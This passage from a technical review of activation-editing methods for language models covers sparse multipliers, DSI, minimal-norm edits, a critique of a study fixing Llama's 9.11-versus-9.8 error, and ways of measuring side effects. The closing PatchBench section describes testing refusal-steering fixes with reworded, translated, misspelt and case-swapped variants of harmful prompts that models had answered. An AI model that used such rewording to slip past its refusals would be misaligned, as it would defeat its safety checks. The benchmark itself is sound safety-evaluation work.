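where $m$ is the margin by which the intended token should win and $D$ is the KL divergence. A fix set needs only the first half of the first term, since nobody who is correcting an error also wants a setting that produces it.

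The second term works against the first because it compares the probabilities of all tokens, including the two answers, and so penalises the intended change along with the unintended ones. Leaving the two answer tokens out of the comparison would remove much of this conflict.

The third term is the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the multipliers instead of counting the nonzero ones. It is easier to optimise than a count, but training tends to leave many multipliers close to zero but not at it. Stoehr and colleagues ignore values below 0.01 when they count. For a fix set, one would have to set these values to exactly zero and check that the answer is still right, because many small changes can add up.

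They tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters from the GPT-2 and Pythia families and compared the multipliers with steering vectors trained on the same objective. For a 19-token prompt in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, one multiplier per layer and position makes 912 multipliers, while steering vectors at the same places have 1,459,200 adjustable numbers. They then searched over settings of $m$, $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_M$ and identified the results that no other result beat on both of two criteria. The multipliers supplied about half of these results when the criteria were flipping the answer and leaving other tokens alone, and about 85% when the criteria were flipping the answer and staying sparse.

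The 85% figure depends heavily on measuring sparsity by the number of non-negligible parameters. Editing one vector in GPT-2 XL counts as 1 parameter with a multiplier and up to 1,600 with a steering vector, although both edits change the whole vector. The difference might be much smaller if edited vectors were counted instead.

The multipliers also did worse than steering vectors in a direct comparison. In the smallest GPT-2, with the same settings for both methods, the average shortfall on new country questions (the first term with $m = 0$, so lower is better) was 1.57 for multipliers and 0.12 for steering vectors. Both did badly when the task was worded differently, at 2.66 and 2.16. A variant that calculates each multiplier from the activation scored 0.30 on the new questions and 2.10 on the different wording. It also works on prompts of different lengths, because its multipliers are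 not tied to token positions.

Most of these results come from training on a dataset, but the method can also be trained on a single prompt. When Stoehr and colleagues trained steering vectors five times on one prompt, the vectors pointed in a different direction each time, though the pattern of how much each location changed was more consistent. One failing case evidently doesn't determine a unique edit, so before interpreting a learned direction, it is worth checking that a second training run finds it again.

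### Distributed Sparse Interventions

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, replace the price per edit with a fixed limit $n$ on the number of edits. Their units are the single numbers in the outputs of the attention heads, at the last token of the prompt, and they call these neurons. (The MLP neurons are not among them.) The method, DSI, adds to each chosen neuron a multiple of the average difference $a'_i$ between runs that show the desired behaviour and runs that don't:

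$$\tilde{a}_i = a_i + s_i\,a'_i, \qquad \text{with at most } n \text{ of the } s_i \text{ different from zero}$$

The search starts with $n$ neurons chosen by a gradient estimate much like attribution patching, each with $s_i = 1$. It then adjusts the strengths of all neurons together, keeps the $n$ largest, sets the rest to zero and repeats this for up to 50 steps. It starts over from ten slightly different points to avoid getting stuck with a poor set.

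Ernst and colleagues give a small example of why repeated estimates matter. Suppose a model multiplies two copies of its input, so an input of 3 gives 9. One edit adds 1 to the input before the model copies it, and the other adds 2 to one copy. Separately they raise the output by 7 and by 6, but together they give (3 + 1 + 2) × (3 + 1) = 24, a rise of 15, which is 2 more than the sum of their separate effects. The gradient of the unedited model gives an estimate of 6 for the first edit. Recomputing the gradient with the second edit in place raises the estimate to 8, which accounts for the interaction of 2. The new estimate is still 1 too low because the gradient is a linear approximation and the output is quadratic in the input.

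Real neurons show both effects. In English-to-French translation with Llama 3.2 3B, some of the 16 neurons with the highest estimated benefit lowered the correct word's logit. The best strength also varied between neurons, so a single multiplier for all of them would have been a poor compromise.

The main experiments cover 12 tasks, such as translating a word, naming a country's capital or picking the fruit from a list. For each task, Ernst and colleagues trained on up to 100 prompts that give ten worked examples and up to 100 that give none, then tested on new prompts without examples. On the six tasks whose answer does not appear in the prompt, average accuracy was as follows:

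| Edit | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| function vector, best layer for each task | 57% | 33% | not tested |
| 64 neurons from the first estimate, one common strength | 66% | 53% | 72% |
| 64 neurons from DSI | 89% | 87% | 86% |
| 2,560 to 4,096 neurons from DSI | 90% | 89% | 89% |

A function vector is a steering vector made by adding up the average outputs of heads that matter across many tasks. The third row isolates the benefit of the search because it uses the same starting estimate and number of neurons. DSI often matched the accuracy the model reaches with ten examples in the prompt. On many tasks 4 to 32 neurons were enough, and going from 64 to thousands adds very little.

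The July 2026 abstract describes the smallest sets as "as few as 0.01% of neurons", or about 15 of 147,456 in Qwen3 8B. In the full paper, Ernst and colleagues more cautiously report fewer than 0.1%, which covers sets of up to 64 neurons in all three models. Both percentages leave out MLP neurons and every token position except the last, so the number of neurons is more informative.

These edits elicit a behaviour rather than correct an error. A prompt containing only "Ecuador" doesn't indicate that the user wants its capital, so the model's 1% to 4% accuracy without edits hardly reflects a lack of knowledge. DSI supplies the missing instruction. It is still unknown whether editing so few neurons could correct a wrong answer when the prompt makes the task clear. One could train DSI on a single failing prompt, but with 64 freely adjustable strengths it might simply raise the correct token's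 logit. Optimised constants carry the same risk.

A second experiment suggests that some of the neurons are not specific to the task. Ernst and colleagues used sets of 256 neurons to make Gemma 2 9B include a given concept in its answers. Across the 150 text concepts they analysed, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets. These neurons probably help steer the text whatever the concept.

### Few edits and small edits

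An edit can change only a few activations but change each one a lot. DSI limits how many neurons change but not how far, and the penalty on hard concrete switches is the same for a slight replacement as for a drastic one. The opposite aim is to minimize the total size of the change, however many activation values it involves.

The last step of the model shows the difference exactly, because it is linear. Let $h$ be the final activation, after any rescaling, and let $w$ be the output direction of the correct token minus that of the wrong one. The logit difference is $w \cdot h$, which is negative in a failing run. The task is to find the shortest change $\delta$ that brings it to zero:

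$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad w \cdot (h + \delta) = 0$$

Any $\delta$ consists of a part along $w$ and a part at right angles to it. The second part has no effect on $w \cdot \delta$ and only adds length, so the shortest change has none of it and equals $c\,w$ for some number $c$. Substituting this gives $w \cdot h + c\,\|w\|^2 = 0$, and therefore

$$\delta = -\frac{(w \cdot h)\,w}{\|w\|^2}, \qquad \|\delta\| = \frac{|w \cdot h|}{\|w\|}$$

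This produces a tie, and any further step along $w$ puts the correct token ahead of the wrong one. (A third token may still beat both, since the formula considers only two.)

Take $w = (3, 4)$ and $h = (2, -4)$. The logit difference is 6 − 16 = −10, and $\|w\|^2$ is 25, so $\delta = 0.4 \times (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6)$. The new activation is (3.2, −2.4), for which the difference is 9.6 − 9.6 = 0. Changing one coordinate alone also works, but takes a longer step:

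| Change | Coordinates changed | Sum of sizes (L1) | Length (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| (0, 2.5) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (3.33, 0) | 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The shortest change alters every coordinate in which $w$ is not zero, which in practice means all of them. Penalising the sum of the sizes of the coordinate changes instead favours (0, 2.5), because each unit of change has the most effect where $w$ is largest. A penalty on the number of changed coordinates is the same for either single-coordinate change, even though one is longer.

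The gap between changing the fewest coordinates and making the shortest change grows with the number of coordinates. If $w$ has 4,096 entries of equal size, a change to one coordinate has to be 64 times as long as the shortest change, which moves every coordinate by 1/4,096 as much. In earlier layers the logit difference is not linear in the activations, but the gradient can replace $w$ for a first estimate. The same reasoning can also be used to find the smallest change to a model's weights that corrects a failure.

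A small change can correct a failure without explaining it well. At the last layer, $\delta$ depends on the two tokens and the size of the gap. The same formula would work as well for any other pair of tokens, so it does not show why the model preferred the wrong token.

*Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) minimises the size of the change across many answers. Its method, RADIANT, first trains a linear classifier on each attention head's output to separate true answers from false ones. It then looks for the formula that moves nearly all the outputs classified as false to the true side while changing them as little as possible. For a single activation, this is the derivation above, with the classifier's direction in place of $w$.

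The size of the change depends on that condition. In the main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues required the average edited activation to lie 15 standard deviations inside the true side, a value they chose by tuning. This is far more than crossing the boundary requires. An edit that only just crosses the classifier's boundary may not change the model's answer, because the classifier does not produce that answer.

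FLORAIN, a similar method introduced in *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (Jiang, So and colleagues, 2025), trains an edit to move activations into an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that represents the activations of good answers. The loss is the distance that remains between the edited activation and the ellipsoid. An activation that lands inside has a loss of zero however far it moved, so FLORAIN does not penalise the size of the edit. It changes all the heads in one layer, whereas RADIANT changes only the heads in its layer whose output the classifiers flag.

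Both methods learn from TruthfulQA, a dataset of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of answers that are true multiplied by the share that are informative, as judged by two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5. On Llama 2 13B, a chat model from 2023, the score rose from 51.9% to 60.7% with FLORAIN and to 63.7% with RADIANT. The gains were smaller on Llama 3 8B, from 32.9% to 36.8% with FLORAIN and to 37.8% with RADIANT. Even with RADIANT, well over half of the answers from Llama 3 8B were false or uninformative, so a general edit of this kind can't replace a search for the change that would correct a particular answer.

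## A worked case: the model that says 9.11 is larger than 9.8

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model Meta released in 2024, often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Two groups have corrected this error by editing activations, one in attention heads and the other in MLP neurons. Readers can check most of the claims about this case with a little arithmetic.

### How the error became known

The problem arose in a dispute over vote shares on a television show, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Talent Show Exposes Stupidity of AI — and Some Humans*. Most chatbots, and a surprising number of people, said that 13.11% was higher than 13.8%. In July 2024 the researcher Bill Yuchen Lin and the prompt engineer Riley Goodside publicised the problem on X. The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024) reported that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both said 9.11 was larger than 9.9. *Comprehension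 Without Competence* (2025) describes Claude Sonnet 4 still making the mistake a year later, although it could correctly explain how to compare decimals.

Sometimes rewording the prompt is enough to correct the error. TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) reports that ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Kimi answered correctly once users added "in terms of numerical value". This suggests the models may have been treating 9.11 as something other than a decimal. For example, in software, version 9.11 comes after version 9.8.

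### The layer 10 fix

In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model answered "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" correctly in what he calls the simple format, where the prompt ended in "Answer:". It answered wrongly in the Q&A format, where "Q:" came before the question and "A:" after it, and usually also in the official chat format. Sandoval therefore used the simple format for the donor run and the Q&A format for the failing run.

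Sandoval first used the logit lens, which turns the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token scores as if the model ended there. At layer 25 of 32, the token "9" had a probability of 22.2% in the simple format and 0.3% in the Q&A format, where "both" was more likely. He takes "9" as the start of the right answer, but it is also the start of "9.11", so the lens may show only the layer at which a numeric answer becomes likely. A useful logit difference has to compare "8" with "11" after the model has written "9.", and Sandoval doesn't report that comparison.

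He then copied activations from the donor run into the failing run, in units of different sizes:

| Activations copied | Correct answers reported |
|---|---|
| Everything in layer 10 | 0% |
| MLP output of layer 10 | 0% |
| Attention output of layer 9 or 11 | 0% |
| Attention output of layer 10, all 32 heads | 100% |
| The same, only the 16 even-numbered heads | 100% |
| The same, any 8 even-numbered heads | 100% |
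| The same, 7 or fewer even-numbered heads | 0% |
| The same, any number of odd-numbered heads | 0% |

Copying layer 10 attention in the other direction, from the Q&A format into the simple one, made the model give the wrong answer. Sandoval concludes that even-numbered heads compare numbers while odd-numbered heads do something else. If all this is right, 12,870 equally small sets of heads can fix the error, one for each way of choosing eight heads out of sixteen.

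### Misplaced activations

Copying whole layers produced strings like "://://php". Sandoval infers that the two formats use incompatible representations, but that can't explain the output if the patch worked as intended. If every token in the failing run had received the vector of the corresponding token in the donor run, the computation from that layer on would have matched the donor run's, and the model would have predicted the same next token.

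More likely, the vectors ended up on the wrong tokens. Sandoval matched positions by number, up to the length of the shorter prompt, but the "Q:" at the start of the failing prompt shifts every later token. Matching by number can be sound when the shared text starts at the same position in both runs. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* also used this method, and the researchers confirmed that the user's prompt started at the same position in both runs for all 541 prompts.

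A shift of this kind also affects the successful patch. One layer's attention output is only part of the residual stream, so putting it in the wrong place may do less damage, but it is then unclear what the patch transferred. A control could copy layer 10's attention output from a simple-format prompt about something else. If this also corrects the answer, the correction did not depend on the donor run's information about 9.8 and 9.11.

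It is also unclear which unit Sandoval edited. In the main text he copies attention *output*, but in his reproduction notes he copies attention *weights*, while the information the heads pass on still comes from the failing run. The two edits could easily have different results. One appendix even presents the "Q: … A:" prompt as the one that the model always answers correctly.

### A thousand runs of one prompt

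Sandoval ran his main experiments 1,000 times each and gives a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% for the fix. But he set the temperature to 0, so the model always chose the token with the highest score, and he fixed the random seed and processed one prompt at a time. Repeating a run under these settings should produce the same output, so 1,000 successes on one prompt are no more evidence than one success. The interval also doesn't measure how well the edit would work on another prompt.

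Some of the reported error rates seem inconsistent with these settings. The chat format failed in 95% of 1,000 runs according to one passage and 100% according to another, but identical runs should give either 0% or 100%. Sandoval also compared six models, running each ten times at temperature 0, and reports error rates such as 85%, 95% and 25%, although ten runs can only give multiples of 10%. Either something varied between runs, or the numbers came from a different procedure.

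Determinism also explains the "sharp thresholds" that Sandoval considers a major finding. When he replaced a growing share of the attention pattern, success jumped from 0% to 100% at a share of 60%. A single deterministic answer is either right or wrong, so the success rate will jump this way when the logit difference passes zero, even if the difference rises smoothly. The jump therefore doesn't require the switch between discrete modes of computation that he infers from it.

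*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, has a better design. It covers many separate failures, which makes its counts informative, and it holds some of them out from the search for a mechanism. In a Qwen model, zeroing the attention output of one late layer corrected none of the 44 cases used in that search and none of the 147 held-out cases.

### Seven heads or eight

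Sandoval says he tested every combination of even-numbered heads, and every combination of odd-numbered ones, 50 times each. Each group has 65,535 combinations, so this would take about 3.3 million runs per group and 6.6 million in total. At 100 runs a second, the total would take about 18 hours. But he reports "more than 3,000" trials in total and four to five hours of computing for the whole study.

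He may have tested 50 randomly chosen combinations of each size, which would fit a graph labelled with 50 trials per point. That would still be decent evidence. If 50 random sets of eight all work, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the 12,870 sets fail. But it would not establish that *any* eight heads are enough. Testing every set of seven and every set of eight once would settle that for this prompt, and would take 24,310 runs, or about four minutes at the same speed.

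The paper also contradicts itself about which sets work:

- A heat map shows every even-numbered head correcting the answer alone, while the graph next to it shows failure for anything up to seven heads.
- The introduction states that the fix needs all 32 heads and that "no subset achieves even partial success". A few lines later, eight are enough.

Eight may not be the smallest number of heads overall, even if it is the right number among the even heads. Sandoval tested even and odd heads separately, which leaves out about 4.5 million sets of seven or fewer heads that mix the two. Any of those sets might correct the answer.

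His explanation for the threshold doesn't work either. He identifies five sparse autoencoder features that must all be active for a correct comparison, and says that each even head contributes to two or three of them. On his account, eight heads guarantee all five features, but seven guarantee only four. Yet if one contributing head is enough to activate a feature, then one head per feature, or at most five heads, would activate all five. Some sets of five would therefore have to work, and he reports that none do.

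Alternatively, each head may add a little to the logit difference. Since every set of eight heads works and no set of seven does, the weakest eight would together have to add more than the strongest seven. The strongest seven could then be at most about 14% stronger, on average, than the weakest eight. It would be remarkable for sixteen heads to be that similar, though backup heads that perform the same function do exist.

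The even/odd split is the least plausible claim, because a head's number is only a label. In Llama 3.1, heads form groups of four that share keys and values, and renumbering the heads within a group, with their weights, does not change what the model computes. Nothing in training therefore favours even-numbered heads. If sixteen of the 32 heads were useful and were distributed at random, the probability that they would be exactly the even ones is about one in 600 million. An indexing mistake in the patching code seems a much more likely cause.

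Sandoval's experiment doesn't support his suggestion that using only eight heads for numerical tasks would save 75% of the attention computation, because the other 24 heads kept running. NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads* credits the fix with a 60% improvement in accuracy and no effect on overall performance, but Sandoval reports neither result. The 60% is apparently the share of the attention pattern that he had to replace.

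Nobody seems to have published a replication or critique of the study as of October 2026. Rerunning it would settle most of these questions, and the public model and short prompt make that easier. Sandoval links to an anonymous code repository, but his links to the stored activations and a demonstration are placeholders.

### Other pairs of numbers

Sandoval also tried four other pairs:

| Pair | Simple format | Q&A format | Layer 10 edit |
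|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | right | wrong | corrects the answer |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | unclear | wrong | fails |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | right | right | not applicable |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | right | right | not applicable |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | right | right | not applicable |

The model makes the error on only two pairs, and the edit corrects one of them. In an appendix, Sandoval counts four successes out of five, which must include three pairs that needed no correction. The failure on 10.9 and 10.11 is also weak evidence, because the model gave no clear answer for that pair in the simple format, so the patch had no reliable right answer to copy.

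In both failing pairs the larger number comes first, so the fix has another possible explanation. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how Qwen2.5-7B picks the larger of two numbers. Patching from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10 made the model answer 3. The patch had carried over the fact that the larger number came first, not the number's value. If Sandoval's edit also carries over position, it corrects the answer without making the model better at comparing numbers.

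One can test whether an edit transfers "the first one" by asking "Which is bigger: 9.11 or 9.8?" in the failing run while keeping the old donor run. If it does, the model will now answer 9.11. Sandoval doesn't report trying this.

### Transluce's neurons

The other, older fix uses Monitor, a tool released in October 2024 by Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Monitor shows which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct respond to a prompt and lets the user strengthen or weaken them. It relies on a database that describes every neuron in the model. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these descriptions, written by a fine-tuned language model, are about as good as a human expert's by automated measures.

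Monitor suggested a fix without a donor run, by grouping the active neurons by theme and flagging themes that seemed out of place. For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, Sandoval recounts, it mainly flagged neurons related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. Turning these down reduced the error rate by 21%, though he does not say whether this means 21 percentage points or a fifth of the errors. The result is far from a perfect repair, which makes it easier to believe.

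A user commenting on Transluce's launch announcement described a similar correction to Llama's answer that "berry" has no rs. Monitor showed active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. With those neurons suppressed, the model counted two. This is one anecdote without a control, but it shows that the approach isn't limited to decimals.

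### What the two fixes say about the cause

Transluce's fix suggests that unrelated associations with "9.11" interfere with the comparison. Sandoval's suggests that the prompt format causes the attention heads in layer 10 to process the comparison incorrectly. Both explanations could be true. The format may change what these heads pass on, which may lead neurons in later layers to treat 9.11 as a date. In that case, the two edits act on different stages of the same process.

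An experimenter could test this by applying the layer 10 attention edit while holding the suspect neurons in later layers at their values from the failing run. If the answer becomes wrong again, the edit works through those neurons; if it stays right, the edit works some other way.

Sandoval's measurements make a strong link between the two less likely. He used Monitor to find ten neurons that respond to "9.11" and compared their activations in the simple and chat formats. The most active one measured 1.68 when the model was right and 1.80 when it was wrong, and the others differed by at most 0.12. These neurons may push the model towards 9.11 about equally in both formats, and the format may determine whether that push is enough to change the answer. Suppressing them could then correct the error even though they don't cause the difference between the failing run and the donor run.

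This would also explain why Sandoval's attempt at steering failed. He calculated the difference in activation between correct and wrong runs for eight neurons and added multiples of it, but most of them had hardly any difference to add. Patching from a donor run has the same limitation. If these neurons are equally active in both formats, no search that uses the simple format as the donor would find Transluce's fix.

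Neither fix rules out a more basic cause. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to tokenisation. A model receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", and then compares 11 with 9. This is plausible but incomplete, because the numbers have the same tokens in the simple format, where the model answers correctly. It would also predict errors on 8.7 and 8.12, where 12 is more than 7, and on the other two pairs that the model got right. The September 11 explanation is too narrow, since it fits 9.11 but not 10.11. Bible verses could account for 10.11, but then the model should also get 8.12 wrong.

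The model may well have the right comparison available and fail to use it. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked several small open models to compare numbers in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A linear classifier identified the larger number from the activations with over 90% accuracy, while the models' own answers were right only 50–70% of the time. If the same is true of 9.8 and 9.11, an edit only has to give the existing comparison more influence on the answer or weaken whatever competes with it, and there are many places in a model to do either.

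The number of places where an edit corrects the error depends on how close the failing run was to the right answer, since even a random edit might flip a near miss. Changing "A:" to "Answer:" is nearly enough to correct it, which suggests a narrow margin, but without the logit difference between "8" and "11" we can't tell whether either fix found something specific to the error.

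## Measuring side effects

An edit that makes Llama answer that 9.8 is larger than 9.11 could also make it answer that software version 9.8 is newer than version 9.11, which is wrong. Sandoval didn't report a test of this kind. The formula for the fix-set problem has a term for side effects, $\mathrm{side}(S)$, but leaves open how to measure them. Researchers look for damage at four distances from the corrected case:

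| Where to look | What to compare | What counts as damage |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of the same answer | the text around the corrected word, with and without the edit | changes that the correction doesn't require |
| Inputs the model already got right | the answers before and after the edit | right answers that become wrong |
| Close neighbours of the failure | similar inputs that call for a different response | the correction turning up where it doesn't belong |
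| Unrelated abilities | exam scores, or text on other subjects | lower scores, or text that changes for no good reason |

If the experimenter edits only the failing run, only that run's answer can change. The last three comparisons matter when an edit stays on for other inputs, or when the experimenter wants to know how specific it is. Running a fix set on a new input requires two decisions that its definition doesn't settle: whether to store the donor's values as constants or make a new donor run for each input, and which token positions to edit. Edits at chat-template tokens carry over easily, but an edit at the word "Colosseum" has no obvious counterpart in a prompt about income tax.

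### The rest of the answer

The quickest check compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the edit. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) averages the KL divergence between these two distributions over many prompts. It also divides the average by the size of the steering effect, so that a strong edit doesn't look worse than a weak one just because it steers the model more.

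Plain KL divergence can rank an edit with more side effects as the better one. Suppose the unedited model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.60, "Canberra" 0.30 and everything else, treated here as a single token, 0.10. One edit swaps the two cities' probabilities and changes nothing else. Another raises "Canberra" to 0.45, lowers "Sydney" to 0.35 and doubles everything else to 0.20. Both edits make "Canberra" the top answer. The first has no side effects but a divergence of 0.21, while the second has a divergence of only 0.13 because it moves less probability between the cities. Adding the two cities' probabilities together before comparing corrects the ranking, giving divergences of 0 for the first edit and 0.04 for the second.

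LOCA's test reads only the first token. For longer text, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures how surprising the edited response is to the unedited model:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, s,\, q)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the edited response, $q$ is the question, and $P$ is the unedited model's probability for each token. The system prompt $s$ contains instructions for the behavior that the steering is meant to produce. The baseline is the same quantity for the unedited model's response under that prompt. A much higher value for the edited response than for the baseline suggests that the edit has made the text unnatural.

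Repetitive text can score well on this measure because it is easy to predict. Counting tokens helps to catch such cases. When the same researchers steered a model towards compassion, one of their three methods lengthened the responses from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens at high strength, while the other two produced responses no longer than the baseline.

Some later changes in the text should follow from the correction. Once the model has written "Canberra" instead of "Sydney", the next sentence should no longer mention the Opera House. It would be fairer to give the unedited model the corrected word, let it continue from there, and compare the two models' continuations. Any difference would then come from the edit rather than the new answer.

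### Fix rate and break rate

The break rate measures an edit's side effects on inputs that the model already handled well. It is the share of originally right answers that the edit makes wrong. The fix rate is the share of originally wrong answers that the edit makes right.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) uses both rates to study a web agent, a language model that operates a browser. At each step, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received a summary of a live web page and a list of possible actions, and had to choose one. It often hallucinated an action that wasn't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's website, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed. Of 2,071 actions in 300 episodes, 32.6% were hallucinated.

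Aghzal and colleagues first tried strengthening attention heads and weakening MLP layers, and ranked dozens of combinations by fix rate minus break rate. The best one tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the MLP outputs of layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Strengthening the heads of layer 27 as well raised the break rate to 27.6%. The lowest-ranked edits multiplied single components by ten and broke every valid action. Milder damage could be subtle. In one edited run, the model wrote "for-job-seekers" where the page had "job-seekers", which is enough to break the action because the name has to match exactly.

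Steering worked far better. It used a linear classifier trained to distinguish hallucinated from valid actions based on the residual stream at layer 17, at the point where the model starts to write its choice of page element. Steering then pushed the activation towards the valid side. At the best strength, this fixed 85.4% of the hallucinated actions and broke 7.0% of the valid ones.

The fix rate and the break rate both depend on which actions count as correct. In this study, an action is valid if it is in the list, even if it does nothing for the task. An edit that made the agent scroll at every step would therefore have a perfect fix rate and a break rate of zero.

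### The share of answers that were wrong

Subtracting the break rate from the fix rate gives both the same weight, although they are shares of different groups. If an edit fixes 60% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones, the difference is 55 points however many answers were wrong before the edit. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the edit fixes 60 and breaks 45 of the other 900, for a net gain of 15. If only 50 were wrong, it fixes 30 and breaks about 48 of the other 950, for a net loss of about 18.

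Let $e$ be the share of inputs that the model got wrong, $F$ the fix rate and $B$ the break rate. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = e\,F - (1-e)\,B$$

which is positive only if $e$ is greater than $B/(F+B)$. For the edit above, this threshold is 5/65, or 7.7%. Simple subtraction ranks edits correctly when exactly half the inputs were wrong. *HalluPrism* (2026), which applies the same arithmetic to models that process images, draws the practical conclusion: if a model is right more than half the time, lowering the break rate by one point is worth more than raising the fix rate by one point.

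The web agent's steering results show how much the error rate matters. The last two columns give the change in valid actions per 1,000, first at the study's own error rate and then at an assumed rate of 5%.

| Steering strength | Fix rate | Break rate | Fix minus break | 326 wrong | 50 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 43.9 | +143 | +22 |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 72.5 | +226 | +8 |
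| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 78.4 | +231 | −24 |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% | 18.6 | −44 | −263 |
| 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% | −96.9 | −653 | −921 |

A strength of 40 gives the largest difference between the rates, and it is also the best setting for this agent, though barely. For an agent that hallucinates 5% of its actions, a strength of 40 does harm and the weakest setting is best. At a strength of 60, the difference is still well above zero, but the agent would do worse than with no edit, even at the original error rate.

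The break rates are also uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 41 hallucinated and about 130 valid actions, so the true break rate behind the 7.0% could plausibly be from 4% to 13%. Even if none of the 130 valid actions broke, the true rate could still be 2.3%. At that rate, about 22 of 950 valid actions would break, which would cancel the whole gain at the weakest setting. Testing an edit to a model that is usually right therefore requires many more right answers than wrong ones.

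Both rates can change with the format of the prompt. When Aghzal and colleagues presented the possible actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, the same steering vector fixed 58.1% of the hallucinated actions and still broke 7.0% of the valid ones. The model would therefore have to hallucinate 10.8% of its actions, up from 7.6%, for the edit to fix as many as it breaks.

### What the totals hide

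When a model has more than two possible answers, steering can move it from one wrong answer to another. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, steer models that choose among four actions: answering directly, calling a tool, asking for clarification or declining. In 87 test cases, Qwen3-8B called a tool when it should have declined. Steering stopped the tool call in 52 of them, but the model declined in only 38 and took a different wrong action in the other 14. The fix rate is 44%, but counting every case where the tool call stopped would give 60%.

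Many edits apply only when a detector finds signs of a failure. This protects most right answers, but it also makes the usual break rate, the share of all originally right answers that the edit makes wrong, look better than it should. In Phi-3.5-mini, Li and Li's intervention raised the number of right decisions by 55 on a test set of 548. The detector fired on 93 decisions that were already right, and the edit broke 52 of them, which implies that it corrected 107 wrong ones. The edit therefore broke 56% of the right decisions it touched. If the model had originally made 300 right decisions, a hypothetical figure, the usual break rate would be only 17%.

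The first percentage describes how the whole system will perform with the detector in place. The second describes the edit itself and shows what would happen if the detector became less accurate on new inputs. Li and Li's formal test for a repair limits the first percentage, and they report that no setting they tested met their standard on the second.

### PatchBench

A random sample of prompts that the model already answers correctly may be a poor test of a narrow edit, because most of them have nothing to do with the failure. An alternative is to look for damage in cases similar to the failure. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) does this for failures in which a model answers a harmful request that it should refuse.

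The researchers began with 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets and kept 15,314 after removing duplicates and unsuitable items. Eight open models, from Qwen2.5-3B to Llama-4-Scout, answered each prompt, always choosing the most likely token so that the results were repeatable. WildGuard, an automatic classifier, identified 6,380 responses that were unsafe and answered the request. A language model then compared these in pairs to rank them by harmfulness. The researchers read the 200 top-ranked responses from each of the eight models and kept 50 per model. This left 400 verified failures, each tied to the model that produced it.

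For each failure, another language model, Mistral Large, writes 29 neighbours:

- 19 harmful variants keep the intent but change the form. They comprise ten paraphrases, two translations, three changes of punctuation, three misspelt or ungrammatical versions and one with upper and lower case swapped.
- Five harmless prompts keep the structure of the request but replace its purpose.
- Five more harmless prompts reuse its key words in an innocent context. If the failure concerned weapons, for instance, one might ask how museums preserve old ones.

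The Harmful Neighbour Correction Score is the percentage of the original prompt and its 19 harmful variants that the model refuses. The Benign Neighbour Preservation Score is the percentage of the ten harmless prompts that the model does not refuse. A selective fix scores high on both, while an edit that makes the model refuse everything scores 100 on the first and 0 on the second.

Canesse and colleagues tested four methods on four of the models:

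- AST, short for activation steering, adds a refusal direction to the middle layers on every prompt.
- CAST, or conditional activation steering, adds the same direction only if an earlier activation resembles those of unsafe prompts.
- AlphaSteer calculates the added vector from the activation, using a matrix designed to give almost zero for harmless requests.
- AdaSteer adds one direction that promotes refusal and another that counteracts it on harmless requests, and sets the strength of each according to the prompt.

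In the results, the first number in each cell is the correction score and the second is the preservation score.

| Model | No edit | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | AST | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 |
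| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

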